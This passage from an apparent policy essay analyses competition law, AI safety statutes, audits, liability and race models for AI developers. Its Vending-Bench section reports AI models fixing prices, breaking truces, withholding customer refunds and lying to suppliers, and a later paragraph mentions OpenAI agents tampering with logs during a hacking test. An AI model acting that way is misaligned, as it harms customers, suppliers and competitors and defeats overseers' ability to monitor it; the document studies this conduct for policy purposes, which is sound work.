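An agreement between makers of washing machines is a more encouraging precedent than the car case. Members of the trade association CECED, who made nearly all the machines on sale in Europe, agreed to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient ones, and the Commission approved the agreement in a decision published in 2000. It counted buyers' lower electricity bills and the reduction in pollution as benefits, and estimated that the reduction in pollution was worth more than seven times the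 extra cost of the more efficient machines. The makers continued to compete on everything else, including price and design.

This decision comes close to allowing rivals to agree not to build a dangerous kind of product. An agreement to exclude unbounded maximisers would leave developers free to compete on the quality of their bounded systems. A general slowdown would be harder to defend, because leading developers compete mainly on capability. The developers would also have to show that a narrower measure, such as better tests before release, would not achieve the same benefit.

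European law, unlike *Professional Engineers*, lets companies argue that subscribers gain more from safety than they lose from slower progress. Suppose an agreement reduces the value of a subscription by 5 euros a month, or 60 euros a year, and a subscriber would pay 5 euros to reduce her chance of dying that year by one in a million. She is better off if the agreement reduces that chance by more than 12 in a million. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow benefits to society to count if the beneficiaries substantially overlap with the consumers in the market, and a catastrophe that threatened everyone would threaten subscribers too.

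Developers would struggle to prove that their agreement reduces risk. The washing-machine makers could measure how much electricity each model used, and energy labels already sorted the machines into classes. No developer can yet measure a reduction of 12 in a million in the risk from its systems. A court would also want to know whether developers outside the agreement would carry on and leave the risk as high as before.

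## Competition law against what maximising systems do in markets

Competition law obstructs pacing agreements between developers, but it also applies to deployers, where it may favour restraint. A profit-maximising agent can gain by fixing prices with rivals, and competition law can take that gain away. But pricing agents can also reach high prices without an agreement, and it is then much less clear that their owners have broken the law.

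### How prices rise without an agreement

Suppose two vending machines side by side sell the same drink to 100 customers a day. Each bottle costs the operators $1.50. If both charge $2.15, they split the customers and earn $32.50 each. An operator that drops its price to $2.14 wins all the customers and earns $64, a gain of $31.50. If its rival then starts a price war in which both charge $1.60, each earns $5 a day, $27.50 less than at $2.15. Undercutting for a day therefore loses money if the war lasts two days or more.

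The two operators can keep prices high without promising each other anything, as long as each expects a price cut to bring retaliation. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it becomes easier as rivals respond faster. If the rival checks prices once a week, the undercutter makes an extra $220.50 in profit, and it would take a price war of more than eight days to deter the cut. If the rival uses software that checks every minute, the undercutter has almost nothing to gain.

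An agent that maximised only today's profit would always undercut its rivals. Most owners want an agent that maximises profit over a long period, which gives it a reason to keep the price high.

Early experiments used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that independent Q-learning programs can settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. These programs first need long and costly training, which made some economists doubt that the result mattered in practice, but language models come already trained.

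### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and chose a price. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a computer.

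The table gives benchmarks for this market, calculated from the experiment's demand formula. A unit costs 1 to make.

| | Price | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete | 1.47 | 22 each |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 34 each |
| One firm undercuts the monopoly price | 1.67 against 1.92 | 41 for the undercutter, 20 for its rival |

Fish and colleagues told all the agents to maximise long-run profit. One prompt then repeated that aim, while the other included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. They ran each version 21 times. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first, and the firms' combined profits came close to the monopoly level.

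One possible reason appears in the agents' notes, where 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset the runs to early periods and replaced an agent's plans. Plans that advised against a price war raised the next price by about 0.04 on average, and plans that advised undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The notes therefore influence prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

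The evidence of retaliation is weaker than the talk of price wars suggests. With the first prompt, after one firm cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent on average, and this response faded over several periods. By a rough calculation from the demand formula, that would cost a firm that undercut once about a third of its gain. Either the agents respond more strongly to large cuts than this average implies, or the expectation of a price war does more to keep prices high than retaliation does.

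Fish and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and with firms that used different pricing algorithms. They concede that their market is far simpler than a real one. Evidence from real markets is still scarce, but Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that German petrol stations' margins rose by about 9 per cent when they adopted pricing software.

### A prompt that divided the market

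Gentler instructions to AI agents can leave customers worse off. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two Google Gemini agents decide how much of two products their firms should make. They tested two prompts, both with the goal of maximising profit. In one they told each agent to dominate the market and outperform its competitor, and in the other they asked for efficient production.

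With the efficiency prompt, each firm took over one product after two rounds. With the aggressive prompt, the agents only partly divided the products, and that took five rounds. Ten rounds per prompt is a small test, and specialising isn't always collusion, since a firm that can make one product more cheaply would make more of it anyway. But the result is consistent with the pricing experiment, in which the agents that read about undercutting charged less.

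### Cartels in Vending-Bench

Agents that can write to each other don't need tacit collusion. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gives a model 500 dollars to run a simulated vending machine for a year. The company prompts the model to maximise profits and its bank balance, and tells it that it will be judged only on the balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately.

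Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated the price of bottled water with a rival in an Arena test, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

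These cartels were often short-lived. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which every model paid $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces. The model also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests saved money and carried no clear penalty.

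But misconduct wasn't necessary for success. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest average balance in the solo runs.

Conduct can also change quickly between versions. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But Opus 5.5 still deceived suppliers. In one run, it told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged prices about 21% lower than those it had really paid. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either, but they also lied to suppliers.

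There were few runs, and the rivals differed between tests. Some models also took into account that they were in a simulation. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. The tests are therefore better evidence that a model told to maximise *can* fix prices and deceive than of how often it would do so in a real shop.

The agents in all these experiments were told to maximise, so the results cannot show whether an agent with a target would collude less. The benchmarks above suggest that this would depend on the target. Two agents that each had a profit target of 25 per period could both stop at a price of 1.54, not far above the competitive price. With a target of 33, they would need a price of about 1.82, most of the way to the monopoly price.

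### Where the law needs an agreement

An emailed promise to charge at least 2.15 dollars is an easy case for a court. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits such an agreement even if one side breaks it the next day, and a firm is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors likewise treat a pricing algorithm as being under the firm's control, just as an employee is.

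Shared software is a harder case. RealPage sold American landlords a program that recommended rents. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that the program let landlords share confidential rent data and align their prices. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' current confidential data to recommend rents.

That would not have affected the GPT-4 experiment, where the agents had access only to public prices. Competitors may also not be liable merely for using the same software supplier. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software. The hotels' licences did not require them to follow the software's recommendations or to share confidential information with one another.

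Separate agents that learn to keep prices high are the hardest case. At a conference covered by MLex (2026), the law professor Eric Posner compared them to two petrol stations that watch each other's signs. Each keeps its price high as long as the other does, and cuts it if the other cuts. American courts don't treat this as an agreement, partly because they would struggle to find a remedy, since a judge can hardly order a station to ignore its rival's price.

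European law has a similar limit. It also prohibits a "concerted practice", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking platform had told travel agencies it would cap their discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from the plan. But firms remain free to adapt intelligently to what their rivals do, and separate pricing agents may be doing only that.

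*AI and collusion* (2026), a statement published in March by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), accepts that the country's cartel prohibition applies to such algorithms only where firms have an agreement or concerted practice. But the CMA can also open a market investigation and impose remedies without proving that the firms had any understanding, so it could act on high prices that separate agents had learned to maintain.

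Choosing a remedy is still difficult. The CMA suggests that firms test how their systems respond to different prompts and explicitly tell the systems not to collude. Jain and Kiran would also require firms to disclose the prompts. Yet neither prompt in the GPT-4 experiment would look suspicious to an inspector, and the one that led to higher prices only repeated that the agent should pursue profit.

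An inspector could learn more by changing a rival's price in a simulation and watching the agent's response, much as Fish and colleagues reset their runs. The test could reveal an agent that punishes every price cut, but it would also flag a shop that simply matches its competitors' prices. The inspector would therefore need to compare prices and profits over a longer period.

### What the threat of a fine can deter

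Suppose a British retailer with a turnover of 100 million pounds can earn an extra 3 million by colluding. The CMA can fine a firm up to 10 per cent of its turnover, here 10 million, so even the largest fine deters the retailer only if the chance of having to pay it is above 30 per cent.

That may be achievable for an ordinary cartel. The CMA screens markets for suspicious prices, offers leniency to firms that confess and pays informants up to 250,000 pounds. But if two agents have separately learned to keep prices high, there may be nobody to confess or inform. Screening can find the high prices, but without an agreement the chance of a cartel fine is close to zero. A market investigation can change what the firms do next, but it doesn't lead to fines for what they have already earned.

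A firm can also comply with cartel law without giving up its maximiser, for example by blocking all messages to competitors and letting the agent learn from public prices. A ban on explicit price-fixing may make tacit collusion more attractive, because it becomes the lawful way to earn the same profit. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later moved towards similar schemes, such as dividing products between the machines.

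Competition law's rules on the abuse of market power apply even without an agreement between firms, so they could cover an agent that drives a dominant firm's rivals out of business. In one Vending-Bench run, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then dictate the competitor's prices. But these rules apply only to firms that are already powerful or, in the United States, close to becoming so. Lying to suppliers and withholding refunds fall under fraud, contract and consumer protection law, whatever the firm's size.

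Competition law concerns harm to customers, suppliers and competitors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a test score, and neither cartel law nor the rules on market power would have given them or OpenAI a reason to stop. Travellers who are falsely told that flights are full are no better protected, because the two booking agencies harm them by competing hard, which competition law encourages.

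## Statutory penalties, audits and liability

A safety statute could protect the travellers and companies that competition law leaves out. It would change every developer's best choice only if it covered unbounded maximisers and its expected penalty exceeded the most any developer could gain by using one.

### What the rules cover

The nearest candidates for preventing a race toward unbounded maximising systems are the European Union's AI Act, Illinois's SB 315, New York's RAISE Act, two auditing laws that California adopted in 2026, and an accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

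| Rule | Conduct it covers | Who detects a breach | Maximum sanction | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Documentation and copyright; for the largest models also risk assessment, mitigation and incident reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Mostly before |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publishing and following a safety framework, annual audits, incident reports | Auditors, state officials, whistleblowers | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Mostly before |
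| New York RAISE Act | Safety disclosures and incident reports | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Mostly before |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary safety assessments; a register of AI auditors | Independent assessors | None for a developer that declines an assessment | Before |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | The external auditor | None | Before |

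None of these rules mentions unbounded maximisers or requires bounded objectives. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "explicit or implicit objectives", whether or not those objectives have a ceiling. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice lists power-seeking among the tendencies they should consider. A developer could meet these duties with an unbounded maximiser by showing that its safeguards are good.

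The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evaded control. An agent that blocks airline seats falls far below this threshold. Either a maximiser or a satisficer might reach it by evading control.

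The Illinois attorney general can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer writes that framework. A developer that never promised to avoid maximisers does not breach its framework by deploying one. A promise to avoid them would work much like the binding agreements that Han and colleagues modelled, because the state could punish the developer for breaking it. However, the threat of a fine gives developers a reason to promise little.

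The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the whole article containing that ban with one on transparency, reporting and disclosure. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

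California's SB 813 and AB 1405 both concern the assessment of AI, but neither law forces a developer to change its system. SB 813 sets up organisations that assess AI systems, under a framework that Senator McNerney's office describes as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

The White House accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. But the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, so a company that announced an external audit and then obstructed it might face a case. The case would punish the deception, regardless of what kind of system the company had built.

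### What is in force in December 2026

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. California's SB 53, a transparency law with fines of up to $1 million, has applied since January 2026.

The other American statutes take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but its duties to follow a published framework and hire an auditor begin only in 2028. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in New York will be able to write further rules. Those rules could make the reporting duties more precise, though the office's power over disclosure may not allow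 it to ban a design.

Federal policy makes the state penalties less certain. According to the National Law Review, President Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI days before New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a court or Congress will block a state law before the developer pays a fine, its expected penalty halves.

### What a fine of 3 per cent could deter

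In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion dollars. In the author's own example, a developer with that turnover would face a maximum European fine of 3 per cent of turnover, or about 1.95 billion dollars. If the Commission catches a fifth of all breaches, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 1.95 billion, or about 0.39 billion dollars.

A reported run rate is usually recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, so it can exceed a growing firm's audited turnover. A firm whose monthly revenue rose steadily from 1 billion dollars in January to 5.4 billion in December would have a run rate of about 65 billion, but a turnover of only 38 billion for the year. The largest fine based on that turnover would be about 1.15 billion. The Commission also uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which lowers the maximum for a firm that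 has grown quickly.

Suppose that deploying a maximiser lets the developer lead the market and earn an extra 3 billion dollars in profit. A fine of 1.95 billion would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, the fine would have to exceed 15 billion, or 23 per cent of turnover. This calculation treats deploying a maximiser as a breach of the AI Act, although deployment alone is not one.

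An order to withdraw the product could cost the developer more than the fine. If Europe provides a fifth of its revenue and half of that is profit, a year without European sales would cost 6.5 billion dollars. With the fine added, the loss could reach 8.45 billion, so a detection rate above about 36 per cent would deter the developer.

Withdrawal is therefore the more serious threat in this example, but the developer could reduce its loss by continuing to sell an older model in Europe. It would also keep its lead elsewhere and whatever it had learned from training the withdrawn model.

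The American fines are far too small to restrain this competition. A firm that earns 65 billion dollars a year takes in 1 million in about eight minutes and 3 million in about 24. Illinois can fine each violation separately, but if 20 per cent of violations were detected, a developer would have to commit about 5,000 before its expected fines reached 3 billion. Bad publicity might cost the developer more than the fine, but the law cannot guarantee that it will.

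### Audits with little behind them

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies mandatory annual audits as the main difference between Illinois's law and those of New York and California. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer or receive a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

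If officials and whistleblowers found 20 per cent of breaches on their own and an audit found 60 per cent of the rest, the detection rate would rise to 68 per cent. The expected penalty would then rise from 200,000 to 680,000 dollars with a fine of 1 million dollars, and from 0.39 to 1.33 billion with the European fine in the example. Illinois thus has a strong method of detection but a small fine, while the AI Act has a much larger fine but no annual outside audit. Even the European fine combined with the audit would not outweigh a gain of 3 billion.

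Under Illinois law, an auditor checks whether the developer has followed the rules and its own framework, so a developer can pass with a system that maximises within that framework. An annual audit may also come too late, since a developer can train, release and replace a model in less than a year.

Auditors in Illinois have weaker incentives than in Bova and colleagues' proposal, where private regulators lose their payment if they miss unsafe work. The Illinois developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the statute sets no penalty for an auditor that misses a breach. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, written before the bill passed, describes procedures for suspending auditors or ending their registration. The threat of either would give auditors a reason to check more carefully.

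### How a weak rule can lower safety

Even a rule that every firm obeys can do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer, which trains a model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a use such as medicine. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The general developer then decides how much safety to build in. The specialist sees that level and either adds more safety or gives up. The firms share the revenue if the product reaches the market, and neither earns anything if the specialist gives up.

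In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's total safety and each of the two firms receives half. Adding an amount x of safety costs a firm x². Each unit of safety a firm adds brings it half a unit of revenue, and the marginal cost is 2x, so without a rule each firm adds 0.25. Total safety is then 0.5, and each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49, slightly less than the two firms already achieve. The general developer can save its whole cost by adding nothing. The specialist then has to supply all 0.49 itself, which costs it about 0.240. Its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it makes a very small profit and stays in the market. The general developer earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875, and total safety falls.

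The table gives results for several rules, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Minimum safety | Safety the general developer adds | Total safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
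| General developer 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| General developer 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Safety requirements for the specialist set anywhere between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety, and the lowest requirements in that range reduce it most. Below 0.375, the general developer earns more by not changing its behaviour. Above 0.5, total safety rises, but the general developer adds only enough to keep the specialist from quitting. The harmful range is wider when the general developer takes a larger share of the revenue.

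A weak rule on both firms can also backfire. If the general developer must add only 0.1 and the specialist must reach 0.45, the general developer cuts its contribution to 0.1 and total safety drops to 0.45. A rule on the general developer alone cannot backfire in this way, because that firm moves first and cannot leave the work to another firm, so a rule that is too weak has no effect.

A stronger rule on both firms has the opposite effect. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more than without a rule. The firms could not reach this result through a promise alone, because once the general developer had added 0.5, the specialist would do best to add 0.25 and stop, leaving the general developer with only 0.125. The rule serves as a commitment device because each firm can rely on the other to do its part.

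Laufer and colleagues extend the model to firms that choose both performance and safety. An interaction term, c, describes how the two affect each other's cost. If c is positive, work on safety makes performance more expensive, and if c is negative, the two are cheaper to improve together. They prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever c, for each firm, is below the smallest of three amounts:

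√(c<sub>p</sub>c<sub>s</sub>), c<sub>p</sub>r<sub>s</sub>/r<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>s</sub>r<sub>p</sub>/r<sub>s</sub>.

Here c<sub>p</sub> and c<sub>s</sub> are the direct costs of performance and safety, and r<sub>p</sub> and r<sub>s</sub> are the revenue each brings in. Under this condition, both firms invest in safety even without a rule, so that investment could fall. If the direct costs are 1 and safety earns half as much as performance, c must be below 0.5. The proof that some rule on both firms makes both better off requires c to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If safety and performance support each other very strongly, the firms may already invest so much between them that a further requirement only costs them money.

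The model has one general developer and perfect enforcement, so it leaves out the race between developers and the difficulty of detecting violations. It also lets safety only increase as the technology passes from developer to specialist, whereas a specialist's changes to a real AI system can undo the developer's precautions. The result is still a useful warning for rules on maximisers. If a weak law applied only to booking agencies and required them to limit how many seats their AI agents block, the developer of the underlying system might stop training it to show restraint, because the agencies would have to add that themselves.

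The new American laws avoid this problem by placing their duties on frontier developers. The AI Act regulates both general developers and specialists, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. Once those duties start, weak requirements for specialists could give general developers a reason to do less, unless the general developers' own duties are strong enough to prevent it.

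### Licences before training

A government could instead require a licence before a developer trains a large model, an option that Anderljung and colleagues discuss in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Inspectors would then need to detect unlicensed training runs rather than hidden maximisers, which may look like any other system. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be hard to hide, because it would take about three months on 30,000 chips, if each did 400 trillion operations a second. Refusing a licence also stops a developer before it can win a prize large enough to outweigh any fine.

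The regulator still has to decide which systems deserve a licence, and tests for a maximiser will pass some dangerous systems and fail some useful ones. Suppose 100 developers apply and five of their systems are dangerous. If the regulator refuses 90 per cent of the dangerous systems and 10 per cent of the others, it stops 4.5 dangerous systems and 9.5 useful ones on average. If each useful system is worth 2 billion dollars to society, wrongly refusing them costs 19 billion dollars. Licensing is then worthwhile only if each dangerous system would do more than about 4.2 billion dollars of harm on average. It is therefore justified for systems that could cause a catastrophe, but not for those that would do far less harm, such as a booking agent that pursues its task too aggressively.

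Regulatory capture is another danger. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Large AI developers have supported some safety rules. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he favoured a new agency to license the most powerful models. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

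The companies' support for SB 315 is weak evidence of an attempt to keep out rivals, because most of the bill's duties don't apply to developers with revenue of 500 million dollars or less. It fits better with a preference for rules that cost them little. Support for a licence requirement before training would be a stronger reason to suspect that they wanted to keep out rivals. If an application cost 50 million dollars, it would take a tenth of the revenue of a firm that earned 500 million, but less than a thousandth for one that earned 65 billion. Lower fees for small applicants would reduce this advantage, though the large firms would probably still have more influence over the tests.

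### Strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, victims must show that a developer took too little care. Strict liability removes that requirement, so they need to show only that the developer's system, or a defect in it, caused the harm. This gives victims a reason to look for breaches that an inspector might miss.

Strict liability also avoids the need to define a maximiser. It makes a firm pay for more of the harm it causes, so restraint becomes more profitable, as in the example of the content service. It could even cover the travellers who find flights shown as full when they are not, if a court recognised their loss.

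The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. However, it compensates people only for injuries and for damage to property or data, so a traveller who merely paid more for another flight would have no claim.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 315 requires similar publications without offering this protection. If both applied, a developer could escape most liability for critical harms by publishing what SB 315 already required.

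The main argument against strict liability is that it may lead firms to withdraw useful systems. Suppose a medical system brings patients 100 million dollars of benefit a year and causes 20 million dollars of harm, even though its maker takes every reasonable precaution. If the maker earns only 10 million from the system and can't charge more, it would stop selling it under strict liability, but not under negligence law, which wouldn't hold it liable because it had taken enough care. Strict liability is therefore better suited to harms that developers can prevent by choosing a different design than to unavoidable errors in valuable services.

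It also remains a penalty after harm, so the limit set by a firm's assets makes the threat weakest for the worst disasters.

### Damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way around that limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would pay for that risk while it could still afford to.

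Suppose a fault in an AI system has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $10 million. If the court adds $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected payment for the larger risk is 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion.

A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. American constitutional law would also probably prevent such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. If punitive damages were limited to nine times the compensation, the court in the example could add only 90 million dollars. The expected payment would be 9 million dollars instead of 1 billion, unless a legislature created a separate penalty.

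Large damages also give developers a reason to hide accidents. Illinois and New York require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California within 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But if reporting an accident could cost 10 billion dollars and the fine for concealing it is 1 million, a developer that cares only about money will conceal it. Whoever discovers the concealment would therefore also need the power to trigger the damages.

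Whistleblowers make concealment riskier. Illinois bars developers from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. California also lets employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the existing duties are. The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test meant to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during a test of hacking ability, so a similar attack in 2027 might qualify. If it did, OpenAI could be fined for failing to report it, but not for the attack itself unless it had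 also broken its own framework.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a developer pay for possible future damages before deployment, through a premium. The developer in the earlier example, worth 5 billion dollars, would not spend 200 million on a precaution that removed a 1 per cent chance of 100 billion dollars of damage, because its own expected loss was only 50 million.

Suppose the law requires 20 billion dollars of cover. A fair premium for the risky system is 1 per cent of that, or 200 million. The developer still risks its own 5 billion if the damage exceeds the cover, which adds an expected loss of 50 million. The precaution now saves 250 million and costs 200 million, so the developer takes it. Any required cover above 15 billion would make the precaution worth taking.

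This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise it charges everyone the same premium, and the precaution again saves the developer only 50 million. An insurer therefore has a reason to send its own inspectors, who would raise the detection rate. But these inspectors would find it as hard as public inspectors do to recognise a maximiser, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base premiums on. They may refuse to cover unfamiliar systems, including safe and useful ones, or charge more than a small developer can pay.

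Insurance also does not remove the limit that a firm's assets place on the damages it can pay. If several developers use similar methods, one fault could affect all their systems at once and bankrupt their insurers. Nuclear power faces a similar problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together, these provide about 16 billion dollars. The Act caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress decides how to compensate victims for anything above it.

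## The number of competitors, the size of the prize and national borders

A government can deter developers from using a maximiser by raising fines or the chance of detection. It can also reduce what a developer gains by using one, so that a smaller fine is enough. That gain depends on the number of competitors, the share of the prize that the winner keeps and the markets open to an offender.

### A race worth less than nothing to the winner

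*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Dividing the same total resources among more firms increases the share devoted to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

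When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

A simpler contest with invented numbers produces the same pattern. Winning is worth 100 to a firm, and if there is a disaster, every firm loses 200, including those that stayed out. A firm that puts a share *a* of its resources into speed wins with probability *a* divided by the sum of all the firms' shares. If it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability 0.2 + 0.8*a*.

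Suppose n identical firms all choose the same share, and one of them raises its share by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)/(n²a), and winning instead of losing is worth 80(1 − a) to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by 0.8ε, and a disaster then costs it 300 (the lost prize plus the damage). The two effects balance at

a = (n − 1)/(4n − 1).

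| Firms in the race | Share spent on speed | Risk of disaster | Value of winning | Expected result of racing | Expected result of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 14% | 31% | 6 | −29 | −40 |
| 3 | 18% | 35% | −4 | −47 | −63 |
| 5 | 21% | 37% | −11 | −61 | −72 |
| 10 | 23% | 38% | −15 | −71 | −77 |

With three firms, winning has a negative value, and all three would be better off if nobody raced. Each still races because it expects to lose 47 by racing and 63 by staying out.

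A worse disaster may not change this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is about the timing of deployment. There, a catastrophe that hits everyone enters every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision and its size deters nobody. In the contest above, firms also choose how safely to build, so the size of the disaster does matter. If the loss from a disaster doubles to 400, two firms still race, but each puts 9 per cent of its resources into speed instead of 14.

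### What a government could change

The Chicago model implies that a cap on computing power would reduce the risk in a crowded race but could raise it in a race between two or three firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical level and more dangerous when it is above. A plausible reason is that a firm that expects to gain from winning wants to protect what it wins, while a firm that races only because others do spends any extra money on staying ahead. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

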